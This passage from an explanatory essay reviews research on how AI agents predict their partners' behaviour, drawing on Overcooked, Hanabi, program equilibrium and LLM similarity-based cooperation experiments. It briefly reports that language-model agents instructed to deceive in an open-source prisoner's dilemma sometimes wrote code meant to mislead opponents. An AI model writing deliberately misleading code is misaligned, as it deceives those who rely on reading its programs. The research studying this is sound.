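Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents acted too readily on wrong predictions. If the robot wrongly expects the human to fetch a plate, it may move on to another job, and nobody fetches the plate. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, agents that had to predict wasted less effort than agents that didn't, which fits the idea that they were leaving jobs to each other. The results don't show how often a wrong prediction led to an unfinished job.

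If this is right, better predictions should do less harm. DeepSeek's results follow that pattern:

| Information shared | Robot's lenient accuracy | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 7.1 points |
| Exchanging knowledge | 37.1% | 6.6 points |
| Seeing the partner | 43.8% | 5.2 points |
| Both | 49.0% | 2.4 points |

But the information that improved DeepSeek's predictions might also have helped its agents notice and finish abandoned jobs, regardless of how well they predicted. Gemini's results fit the pattern only loosely, and the Llama models' results don't fit it at all when the agents had to find the objects. With complete knowledge of the objects, the larger Llama model predicted better than in any other condition and lost only 1.6 points of success, or 0.6 if the agents could also see each other. The smaller model still lost 6.2 and 2.3 points in the same two conditions.

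Besides changing what the agents knew about each other, the instruction to predict made the prompt longer and added a list of everything the partner could do. The model could write at most 250 tokens (words or parts of words) before each action, whether or not it had to predict, so an agent that had to predict had less space for its own plan. Asking agents to write something equally long but irrelevant, such as a description of the nearest furniture, would show how much of the harm comes from the extra work.

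We could test more directly whether inaccurate predictions caused the harm by having the software make the partner choose its next action early and tell the agent what it was. If these pairs completed more tasks than pairs that don't predict at all, inaccurate predictions would be to blame. If they still did worse, even certain knowledge of a partner's next action would be of little use to these agents. Until someone runs such a test, the experiment supports only the conclusion that telling these models to predict their partners in this way is a bad idea.

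### When the partner is a person

The simulated human ran on the same language model as the robot, so each agent was working with a copy of itself. Szlatincsán and colleagues think Gemini may have benefited from this, because exchanging knowledge improved its predictions at least as much as seeing the partner did, and two copies that know the same things about the house are likely to have similar plans. A robot working with a person would not have this advantage.

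Chang and colleagues did test people. They had 129 participants control the simulated human, either alone, with another participant controlling the robot, or with a language model controlling it:

| Who did the task | Steps | Success | Subtasks done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 3,047 | 93% | – |
| Two people | 2,370 | 93% | 59% |
| Person with Llama 70B robot | 4,268 | 91% | 16% |
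| Person with smaller, specially trained robot | 3,443 | 92% | 26% |

People finished faster with a second person than alone, but slower with a language-model robot. Chang and colleagues explain that success stayed high with the robot because people adapted to its mistakes, which the simulated human could not do. The robots also did little of the work, so the high success was probably due mostly to the people.

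These results suggest that a robot's bad predictions would do a different kind of harm in a real home, by making extra work for the person. If the robot left a plate because it expected Ana to fetch it, she would probably notice and fetch it herself. They would finish the task, so the success rate wouldn't reflect her extra work.

### Asking about other situations

Szlatincsán and colleagues never asked an agent what its partner would do in a different situation. The instructions describe some of the partner's abilities and may include a division of labor, such as one agent moving an object and the other washing it. The agent then predicts only the partner's actual next action. It does this before choosing its own action, so nothing prompts it to compare how the partner would respond to each of its options.

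An agent deciding whether to leave a job to its partner may need to predict what the partner would do if it left the job, rather than what the partner will do next. Suppose that the robot correctly predicts that Ben will go to the kitchen next. It still doesn't know whether he would come back for the plates if it left them on the dining table, or would assume that the robot was going to bring them. If he would come back, the robot can safely start on the bedroom. Otherwise, the plates will still be on the table when both of them think they have finished.

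## How can an AI agent learn what its partner would do?

A robot might leave the plates on the table because it expects that Ben would come back for them, though it may never have seen him do so. It could have inferred this from how he behaves in other situations, or learned from many earlier partners what to look for. It could also assume that he would do what it would do itself. If its partner were another program, the robot might be able to read the partner's code.

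### Inferring a partner's type from its behaviour

An agent that has a list of the kinds of partner it might meet can use Bayes' rule to work out which kind it has. Each kind, or *type*, is a complete policy. After a history *h*, the probability of type θ is

P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ P(aₜ | sₜ, θ),

where the product runs over the actions the partner has taken so far. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, describe this as the traditional approach in *ad hoc teamwork*, the study of agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met.

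Suppose Ana thinks her partner is equally likely to be Ben, who would take over the chopping board if she left it for the stove, or Carl, who would not. When she briefly steps away, Ben glances at the board 60% of the time and Carl 20%. If her partner glances once, the probability that he is Ben rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75,

and a second glance raises it to 0.9. She has learned something about a swap that she has never tried.

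She could learn this only because her list of types links glancing with moving. Her list might also include Dan, who glances as often as Ben but would stay at the stove. If Ana starts with probabilities of 0.4 for Ben, 0.4 for Carl and 0.2 for Dan, one glance raises Ben's probability only to about 0.55. More glances can never raise it above two-thirds, because they don't distinguish Ben from Dan. If Dan is her partner but Ana has left him off her list, each glance will make her more confident in the false prediction that he would move.

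Designers often can't list the types in advance, so researchers have trained neural networks to find the relevant differences between agents. An early example is *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Rabinowitz and colleagues. One part of their system, an *encoder*, turned recordings of an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers. Another part used those numbers and the current situation to predict what the agent would do. Such a network doesn't need a list of types, but its predictions still depend on the agents it was trained on. If every agent that glanced in training also moved, the network would probably fail to predict an agent like Dan, who glances but doesn't move.

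A partner can also make its goal easier to infer. In *Interactive Inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) simulated two agents that had to press the same button, red or blue, in a small maze. The shortest route to either button takes three moves, and only the last one shows which button the agent is heading for. A five-move route around the edge shows it from the first move. When only one agent knew the correct button, it took a longer route to help the other infer the goal. The other agent learned its partner's current goal this way, but not what the partner would do if the two ended up at different buttons.

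### Writing the partner as a short program

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the list of types. Their method, ROTE, gives the model a record of what an agent has observed and done, and asks for short Python programs that would act the same way. It collects 30 programs, weights them by Bayes' rule and predicts the action with the most total weight across the programs. The idea is that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing.

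Agents don't always act as a program predicts, so ROTE gives the action the program selects a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. In Construction, a grid game with six possible actions, an ε of 0.1 would give the selected action a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02.

Suppose an agent is moving right along the top wall and only two programs are still plausible. One patrols the walls clockwise, while the other goes back and forth between left and right. Both predict "right" until the agent reaches the corner, so ROTE can't tell them apart before then. If the agent then moves down, the odds of the clockwise patrol rise by a factor of 0.9/0.02 = 45. If the programs were equally likely before, the patrol now has a probability of about 98%.

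A program can predict what an agent would do in situations the agent has never been in, and Jha and colleagues tested such predictions. They gave ROTE 20 steps of an agent following one of ten hand-written scripts. They then moved the agent to a different grid and had ROTE predict its next ten actions without changing the weights of the programs. ROTE did better than all three alternatives (p < 0.001): a network trained to imitate the agents, a language model that predicted actions directly, and a method that inferred the agent's beliefs and goals.

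ROTE had been more accurate in the original grid, though, where it predicted 52% of actions correctly over several steps, compared with 34% for the language model and 20% for the method that inferred beliefs and goals. Random guessing would get about 17% right. Jha and colleagues also checked whether ROTE was just exploiting repetitive behaviour in that grid. Its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often agents repeated an action, but 0.30 with how often they returned to the same state, which is not negligible.

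The new grid tests knowledge of dispositions, because ROTE had to predict behaviour in a place where it had never seen the agent. But the scripts also contain rules that may never apply. For example, an agent on clockwise patrol drops any block it is holding. If it holds no block during the 20 steps, an observer sees no sign of this rule. ROTE is meant to produce concise programs, and including the rule would make a program longer without explaining the 20 steps any better. ROTE would therefore probably leave the rule out, and its prediction would be wrong if the agent was later holding a block.

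The language model may also misunderstand the behaviour it does see. In one example, it described a patrolling agent as exploring at random. ROTE was better than people making similar predictions at some repetitive patterns, but worse at anticipating someone with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. This weakness matters in new situations, because a person with a goal may act quite differently to reach it when the usual route is blocked.

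### Learning about partners through training

An agent might learn to recognise differences between partners just because doing so earns it more reward. Mon-Williams and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup in a small kitchen. Their agent used a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. The agent earned reward for delivering soup and, early in training, for steps towards making it, but not for predicting its partner. It had no component designed to model a partner.

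Each partner could put ingredients in the pot or serve the soup. Partners differed in their *cooldown*, the number of steps they had to wait between actions, which Mon-Williams and colleagues set separately for the two jobs. The agent could choose its partner's job at every step, so it could make more soup if it knew which job the partner did faster. The agent's own cooldown was fixed at 2. When they tried a shorter one, the agent learned a policy that ignored differences between partners, presumably because it could do most of the work itself.

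They compared this agent with three others:

| Agent | Has memory | Trained with varied partners | Chooses partner's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | yes | yes | yes |
| Feedforward agent | no | yes | yes |
| Single-partner agent | yes | no | yes |
| Non-influential agent | yes | yes | no |

The non-influential agent's partners changed jobs halfway through, so that it could see how fast they were at both.

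The main agent made more soup than the feedforward and single-partner agents across five kitchen layouts. It was also better at giving each partner the job they did faster. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times per layout and kept the best, so the results show what such agents can learn but not how reliably they learn it.

The paper describes the test partners as new to the agent. Cooldowns came from {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9} in training and from {0, 2, 3, 8, 10} in testing. Both sets include 2 and 3, so 4 of the 25 possible pairs of test cooldowns could also have occurred in training. The other test values are all within one step of a training value, so the agent had to generalise, but not very far.

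Mon-Williams and colleagues used *linear probes* to find out what the agents remembered about their partners. Linear probes are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal state. Here, the fact was the partner's speed at one of the jobs. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They became more accurate as the agent spent time with its partner, and were most accurate for the main agent. They were least accurate for the non-influential agent, even though it had trained with varied partners and the single-partner agent had not.

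This supports the idea that agents come to represent their partners when they can use the information, but the probe may only be detecting which job the agent has chosen. The main agent usually gives its partner the faster job, so its choice alone would indicate something about the partner's speeds. The non-influential agent makes no such choice. A more convincing test would change the part of the internal state that seems to represent speed and check whether the agent then assigns a different job. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related test: starting an agent with the memory from an earlier episode to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner.

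The way the researchers tested the probes also limits what we can conclude. They recorded 20 episodes with each partner in each layout, trained the probes on 16 and tested them on the other 4, so every partner in the test data was also in the training data. The probes might have learned to recognise particular combinations of speeds without learning a general representation of speed. Testing them on partners left out of the training data would help show whether this happened. The probe data also came from 46 partners, more than the 25 that the test cooldowns allow, so some of these partners must have had other speeds.

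In another experiment, the researchers changed the partner in the middle of an episode. They used a version of the agent that had experienced such a change in half of its training episodes, at an unpredictable moment. In the test, the partner was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving for the first 300 steps, and the reverse for the next 300. After the change, soup production recovered in all three layouts tested, and the agent moved its partner mostly to serving. Its internal state also came to resemble its state in episodes where the partner was fast at serving from the start. The agent can revise what it has learned about a partner, at least when it has been trained with such changes.

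Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained "blind" agents that could perceive only their own position, the direction they faced and what they held. Their partners only prepared ingredients, and made random moves with varying frequency. The blind recurrent agent delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory.

The researchers interpret this as the agent modelling a partner it can't see. That is plausible, because an agent could learn a lot from whether the soup was ready when it reached the pot. But the soup counts alone don't establish it. A blind agent without memory can't keep track of what it has just done, so it would do badly with any partner. The comparison with the single-partner agent is better evidence, although training with varied partners also exposes an agent to more varied kitchens. Each test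 partner acted at random either at most 10% or at least 90% of the time, so the agent only had to tell good partners from nearly useless ones.

In the main experiments, the agents learned how fast their partner was, which is an ability, and only some dispositions follow from it. An agent that knows its partner is slow at serving can predict that soup would pile up if the partner were assigned to serve, even if the agent never makes that assignment. But the partners always accepted the job they were given. The agents had no opportunity to learn whether a partner would refuse a job, or would abandon serving to deal with an empty pot. A person who is fast at both jobs might still do either of these things.

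### Assuming that a partner is like oneself

In *projection*, an agent predicts its partner's actions by working out what it would do itself in the partner's place. It can do this for any situation, but it can count on being right only if the partner is an exact copy of itself, as in self-play.

Projection can also help an agent work out what its partner wants. According to Mon-Williams and colleagues, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) used an agent's own policy to infer another's goal by maximum likelihood, and so avoided having to maintain a separate model of the other agent. For each possible goal *g*, the agent asks how likely it would have been to take the partner's actions if *g* were its own goal:

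ĝ = argmax over g of ∏ π_self(aₜ | sₜ, g).

It then chooses the goal with the highest value. If Ana gets out the big pot only when she is making stock, and she sees Ben get it out, she concludes that he is making stock.

This works badly when the partner pursues the same goal in a different way. Suppose oil is burning and Carl fills a jug with water to put it out. Ana would never use water on an oil fire, so if she uses herself as a model for him, she may think he is more likely to be making stock. She would then be wrong about both his goal and his next action. A partner may also have the same goal but different abilities. The agents in Overcooked were equally fast at both jobs, so an agent that assumed its partner was like itself would have no reason to prefer either job for its partner, and would miss the difference that the main agent learned to use.

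Ana could check whether she and her partner are alike by comparing what they do in situations she has seen. If they often differ, she should stop assuming that her partner would do what she would. Even if they agree every time, they may still differ in an emergency, just as two cooks who follow the same recipes every night may respond differently to a fire because they were trained differently.

### Reading a partner's program

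If a partner is a computer program, an agent may be able to read its code to find out how it would respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, this can make cooperation possible even when the players meet only once. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), each player does better in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does.

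Now suppose that each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other before it acts. Ana's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If Ben submits the same program, both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If he submits anything else, Ana's program defects and he earns at most 1. So when both submit this program, neither can gain by switching to another.

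Tennenholtz (2004) called such an outcome a *program equilibrium*. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, define it as a set of programs in which no player can earn more by replacing only their own. Cooperation depends on what Ana's program *would* do if Ben submitted something else, although in equilibrium he never does. If she submitted a program that always cooperated, he would do best to defect. Both programs would cooperate with a copy of the matching program, and differ only in how they treat other programs. Ben can discover this difference by reading them, without defecting to find out how Ana's program would respond.

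The matching program is fragile, because even an extra space in Ben's text would make it defect. Researchers have designed more flexible programs, including some that cooperate if they can prove certain statements about the other program. A program could also run its opponent to see what it does, but if each program simply runs the other before deciding, neither will finish.

An agent has to understand its partner's code to use it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested 12 language models on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. With comments and informative class names removed, the most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 88% of the programs. When almost every other name was scrambled too, it was still right for 84%, so it was not relying mainly on names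 such as "TitForTat".

This result is less impressive if many of the programs always cooperate, since a model that gave the same answer every time could then also do quite well. The models did worse on the 85 programs that involve chance, which is partly unavoidable. A program that cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round has only about a 60% chance of cooperating ten times in a row, so even someone who understood it perfectly couldn't be sure of the outcome.

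The test uses a hypothetical game and gives the model no past behaviour to go on, but it covers only one kind of opponent. Tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator behave the same way against that opponent, so a model could classify both correctly without detecting that only tit-for-tat would retaliate. Asking the model what each program would do after a single defection would show whether it can predict this difference.

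Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage before writing a new one. The new programs then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and each could read its current opponent's code while playing. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive their opponent when this would help.

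The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage. After that, they used it sharply less and relied more on how the opponent had played. The agents still adapted to each other between stages. Another language model judged the programs and found no connection with the opponent's previous program in only 9.9% of cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, programs became simpler over time and often resembled tit-for-tat, which does well without predicting how an opponent would respond to anything else.

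The agents that could deceive sometimes wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. Code is still better evidence of dispositions than a promise, because the program an opponent reads is the one that will play. This holds only until the program is replaced, so an agent that studies its opponent's program from the previous stage may be learning what an outdated program would have done.

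### Knowing only how similar a partner is

Even if agents don't want to reveal their code, or can't prove that they are running it, they might still be able to learn how similar they are. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They asked each model for ten decisions at every score.

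Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, usually switching by somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten decisions at 80%, but stopped cooperating as the score approached 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout, but cooperated somewhat more as the score rose.

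Whether similarity is a good reason to cooperate is controversial. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome. If Ana's partner nearly always chooses as she does, her cooperation is good evidence that he will cooperate too. Under *causal decision theory*, she should consider only what her choice causes. Since her choice doesn't affect his, she should defect even if he is an exact copy. Kundu and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and found that GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason causally. Evidential reasoning was more common in models with higher scores, while concern for the players' combined payoff was rare. The models seem to have cooperated mostly to increase their own payoffs.

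Even for an agent that accepts evidential reasoning, a similarity score leaves something out. Suppose it takes a score of *b* to mean that its partner follows its choice with probability *b*. It still needs to know what the partner does the rest of the time. With the payoffs above, the answer changes how high the score must be before cooperation pays:

| If the partner doesn't follow the agent's choice, it | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting | Cooperation pays if *b* is above |
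|---|---|---|---|
| defects | 3b | 1 | 33% |
| cooperates | 3 | 5 − 4b | 50% |
| does the opposite | 3b | 5 − 4b | 71% |

The models usually assumed that such a partner would defect, but occasionally that it would do the opposite. Kundu and colleagues use a more general version of this reasoning to define a *similarity equilibrium*. Everyone starts with the same strategy. Each player considers switching to another one, and assumes that each partner will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise carry on as before. The original strategy is in equilibrium if nobody expects to gain by switching. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when *b* is at least two-thirds. The 50% in the table is enough to deter a player from switching to certain defection, but she could also switch to defecting with a small probability. She would then gain 2 points when only she defected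 and lose 3 when only her partner did, which would happen about *b* times as often, so she would gain on average if *b* were below two-thirds. The definition is the same as that of a Nash equilibrium when *b* = 0, and requires players to choose the strategy that is best for them if everybody follows it when *b* = 1.

Similarity is less helpful in larger groups. If an agent has nine partners and each independently follows the agent's choice with 95% probability, the probability that all nine do so is only about 63%. Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation based on similarity was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

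The score is useful only if it measures something relevant. Kundu and colleagues calculated scores by comparing how models answered existing sets of questions on subjects such as moral dilemmas, science and personality. The choice of set made little or no difference to how much the models cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that represented random noise. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An agent that cooperates for such reasons has learned nothing about its partner, and a partner that understood this could exploit the agent.

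When the models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated the other model as highly similar. They cooperated more reliably as a result, but the same tendency would make projection risky, because an agent that sees most partners as similar to itself will expect them to do what it would do even in situations where they differ.

### When the partner is a language model

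You usually can't tell what a language-model agent would do by reading its code. The code may show which tools the agent can use, what instructions it receives and when it calls the model. But the model's output depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read a policy from them as they could from a short Python program.

Another agent could watch such a partner and try to summarise its behaviour as a program. Jha and colleagues used ROTE to predict the next type of action of language-model agents doing household tasks, and its predictions were right about 54% of the time. Accuracy fell to 44% when the programs had to follow a rigid set of states and transitions, so the agents' behaviour apparently did not fit simple scripts very well. The test covered only what the agents actually did next.

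If an agent had access to its partner's model, it could run a copy of the partner in an imagined situation. This could answer questions that would be too dangerous to test in reality, such as whether the partner would pour water on burning oil. But the copy would have to be accurate. Kundu and colleagues note that two language-model agents are exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. To predict what a partner would do now, the copy would also need the same history, because a language-model agent's next action can depend on everything in its running text. A partner may have good reasons not to share all this, especially if its instructions contain a user's private information.

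Even a perfect copy may give different answers each time, because language models often generate text partly at random. If the copy responds safely in 100 independent runs, the true rate of dangerous responses could still be as high as about 3%, since a copy with that rate would respond safely in all 100 runs about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The agent also has to think of the right situation to test. A hundred runs with a burning pan may reveal very little about what the partner would do if the smoke alarm went off without a fire.

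## Do games with unfamiliar partners test knowledge of dispositions?

Many evaluations of cooperative agents pair an agent with partners it has never met and measure how well they do together. Few have the agent predict what its partner would do. An agent that has only learned to work with copies of itself should do badly with new partners, so a good score seems to show that the agent understands its partners.

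To check whether a game tests knowledge of a partner's dispositions, we can ask whether an agent without that knowledge could have scored just as well. In the soup example, Ana and her partner make 6 soups a shift if she chops as usual. If she goes to the stove instead, she makes 10 with Ben and none with Carl. If an evaluator replaces Ben with Carl and counts the soups, Ana can score 6 with both men by always chopping, without knowing what either would do if she left the chopping board.

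A score can reveal this knowledge only if having it pays. Let J(π, m) be the expected score when an agent with policy π plays with partner m. The most that an agent can gain from knowing its partner's policy in advance is

E_m[max_π J(π, m)] − max_π E_m[J(π, m)],

where E_m is the average over the partners in the test. The first term lets the agent use the best policy for each partner, while the second makes it use one policy for all of them. For one shift, with Ben and Carl equally likely, the difference is 8 − 6 = 2 soups. If the restaurant doesn't allow swaps, the difference is zero, and no number of new partners would show what Ana knows about them.

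An agent that uses one policy for everyone can still try things out. If Ana tries the swap once, she ends up on average only 3 soups worse off than if she had known in advance. In long games, an agent therefore has little reason to work out beforehand what it can discover during play with little loss.

Evaluators also need to distinguish between a change of partner and a change of situation. If Ana has cooked with Ben for a month and the stove breaks, her plan may show what she expects of him in a situation she hasn't seen him in before. If Carl takes Ben's place on an evening when the stove works, we learn only whether her usual habits suit him. If Carl arrives on the night the stove breaks and dinner goes badly, we can't tell whether she misjudged him or just can't cook without a stove.

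### Strange partners or strange kitchens?

Overcooked, a soup-making game, is one of the most popular tests of cooperation with new partners, and cross-play scores in it are often far below self-play scores. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gives three possible reasons for the gap. An agent may have learned to play badly. It may have learned a good strategy that fails in situations it never met in training. Or two agents may have learned incompatible conventions.

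Gessler and colleagues use a guessing game to show how easily an unfamiliar situation can look like a problem with the partner. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button Alice presses. Ten pairs trained separately, and each did well, but the agents failed with new partners because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice tended to light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice. He didn't know which buttons any of them preferred, and knowing wouldn't have improved his score.

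To find out how much of the Overcooked gap has the same cause, Gessler and colleagues had ten agents practise from a wider range of starting points. At intervals, they paired the agents up, saved every tenth state from the resulting games, and started later training episodes from those states. Each agent still trained only with its own copy. The average scores were:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
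|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, agents did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own copies, even without the varied starts. Gessler and colleagues think these kitchens allow few good strategies, so agents that trained separately play in much the same way. A high cross-play score in these kitchens is no evidence that an agent knows anything about its partner.

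In the other three kitchens, varied starts raised cross-play scores by 55 to 102 points. The agents hadn't trained with each other, so they couldn't have learned how their partners would respond to them. They had mostly learned to keep acting sensibly when the kitchen looked unfamiliar. Older agents failed to do this when Gessler and colleagues tried them in a public web demonstration. If a person left plates on several counters, the agents would stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down.

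Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked failures are largely due to unfamiliar states, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play almost vanished. The gap fell only from 118 points to 71 in Coordination Ring, and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. Some of the remaining gap may come from incompatible conventions, such as walking round the kitchen in opposite directions. The starting states also came from games between the agents later paired in the test, so each agent had practised in situations its future partners had helped create. Agents might improve less with partners from outside this group.

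A low cross-play score doesn't show that an agent has misjudged its partner, because the agent might have failed in the same way if a copy of itself had left the plates in an unusual place.

### Practising in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, extended this idea by varying the kitchen instead of the partner. Their software can generate more than 10¹⁷ kitchens in which the task is possible. They trained an agent in many of these kitchens, always with a copy of itself, and then paired it with separately trained agents in the five standard kitchens, which it had not trained in.

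On average, the agent did better with new partners than agents that had trained in those same kitchens. These included agents trained by *fictitious co-play*, in which an agent practices with many self-play partners, some only partly trained. Practice in different kitchens had prepared the agent for new partners better than practice with different partners in one kitchen.

A much simpler game suggests how this can happen. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points by occupying different green squares. If the squares never move, a pair can learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and each will then head for the same square as a partner that learned the reverse. Jha and colleagues randomised the positions in training. The resulting agents scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout they had never seen, close to the 0.955 that perfect responses would earn. An agent could score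 this well by watching which square its partner heads for and taking the other, without knowing what the partner would do if the agent blocked its way.

The agents trained in varied kitchens may also have learned to avoid collisions with any partner. Jha and colleagues had 80 people play with different agents in two of the standard kitchens, and those trained in varied kitchens collided with people least often. The researchers suggest that avoiding collisions is a norm that works in most kitchens and with most partners. An agent can follow this norm by giving way to everyone, without knowing which partners would have given way to it.

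People also rated these agents as the most adaptive and the least frustrating to play with. But they scored lower with people than agents trained with E3T did. E3T is a method that includes a network for predicting the partner's actions, and its agents had an advantage because they trained in the kitchens used for the test. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to a person can lose points if the person is playing badly. So a team's score may not show how well an agent adapts to its partner, and a person may feel understood by a partner that merely keeps out of the way.

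Jha and colleagues also tested agents in 100 newly generated kitchens. Agents trained with E3T or fictitious co-play, each in a single kitchen, scored zero in all of them. Both the partner and the kitchen were new, but the new kitchen alone is probably enough to explain the failure. The researchers think these agents had learned movements such as going to the third square from the left, which would be useless in another kitchen even if an agent's partner were an exact copy of itself.

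High scores can also mislead. If every training run happens to produce agents that walk clockwise, they will do well together even if they can't adapt to a partner who walks the other way. To guard against this, Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods, and the agents from varied kitchens still did well. This is stronger evidence of general skill, but a skill that works with everybody is what an agent would use if it knew nothing about a particular partner's dispositions.

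### When only one partner knows the recipe

Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which general skill should not be enough. The dish to cook changes, and only one agent can see what it is. Agents that train together easily invent a code, such as putting an onion on the middle counter to signal one recipe, but a new partner won't know it.

In some of these kitchens, the agent that sees the recipe can take a small penalty to press a button that displays it, which makes the partner's private code unnecessary. Other kitchens have no button, but the agents find out whether each delivered dish was correct, so they could in principle develop a code as they play. In the simpler of these kitchens, agents trained in self-play scored 145 with copies of themselves and −81 with new partners, since wrong dishes lose points. Varying the starting states raised the score with new partners only to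 −55, and the best method, fictitious co-play, reached 6.

To understand the onion on the counter, an agent needs to know what its partner would have put there if the recipe had been different. If the partner always puts an onion there, the agent can't infer the recipe from it. These kitchens therefore come closer to testing knowledge of dispositions than the original ones. But an agent could also learn the code by cooking something, seeing whether it was right and remembering which dish went with the onion. We can't tell from the low scores whether the agents misread their partners' signals or had never learned to look for a new code.

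Better state coverage still helped in one of the new kitchens, where varied starts raised cross-play scores from 36 to 112. In that kitchen, the agent that knows the recipe can reveal it by starting to cook. So even in a game with private information, unfamiliar states cause some of the difficulty of playing with strangers.

### Why a hint depends on other hands

Hanabi is the strongest example of a game with partners that requires knowledge of dispositions. Two to five players cooperate to build five coloured piles of cards, each in order from 1 to 5, and score one point per card up to a maximum of 25. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use a token to give a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. The team loses a life when someone plays a card that isn't next in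 its colour's pile, and the game ends if the team loses three lives.

Suppose that Ben points to one of Ana's cards and tells her that it is red. Going only by its colour and the other cards she can see, she thinks there is a probability of 0.25 that she can play it. But she also knows that Ben gives a hint like this 90% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she can play it is

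(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.75.

If Carl gives the same hint 90% of the time in *both* cases, the probability stays at 0.25. If losing a life is as bad as losing a point, playing the card gains Ana half a point on average when the hint came from Ben and loses her half a point on average when it came from Carl.

Ben and Carl give the hint equally often when the card is playable. They differ in what they do when it isn't, so Ana has to consider what her partner would have done if she had held a different card. Predicting his next action would not be enough, because she has to interpret one he has already taken.

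This is knowledge of a disposition, but it concerns situations that come up all the time. After enough games of Hanabi, Ana will have seen what Ben does with playable and unplayable cards, and can estimate both percentages by counting. She doesn't need to work out how he would behave in a situation she has never seen, as she would with the burning oil.

She also doesn't need the percentages if she follows a convention, such as always playing a single card that her partner points out. With Ben, this convention would lead her to the same decision as Bayes' rule. An agent can learn it from reward alone, without ever representing what its partner would do with other hands. Several reinforcement-learning methods have scored about 24 out of 25 in Hanabi self-play, where an agent plays with a copy of itself, but the scores drop substantially with unfamiliar partners. We therefore can't tell from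 the self-play score whether an agent reads hints by reasoning about its partner or by following a convention that the partner happens to share.

### Language models playing Hanabi

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models released in 2024 or 2025. In the main experiments, the same model filled every seat, and each model played ten games with each number of players from two to five. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, roughly the lower quartile of scores from more than 80,000 games that people had logged on the website BoardGameGeek.

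The models' scores depended considerably on the help they received. One prompt gave them little more than the state of the game. Another listed what each player could deduce about their cards, supplied general strategies and told the models to calculate probabilities. Most of the models designed for step-by-step reasoning did better with the fuller prompt, while nearly all the others did worse. When four of the best models had to keep their own notes instead of receiving deductions from the software, their average scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points.

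A low score may thus reflect poor record-keeping. Some models also misunderstood the rules. One played a green 5 on a pile that had reached only 2 and wrote that this would gain three points. Ramesh and colleagues report that models often failed to anticipate what their teammates were likely to do, but the total score doesn't separate this failure from all the other errors.

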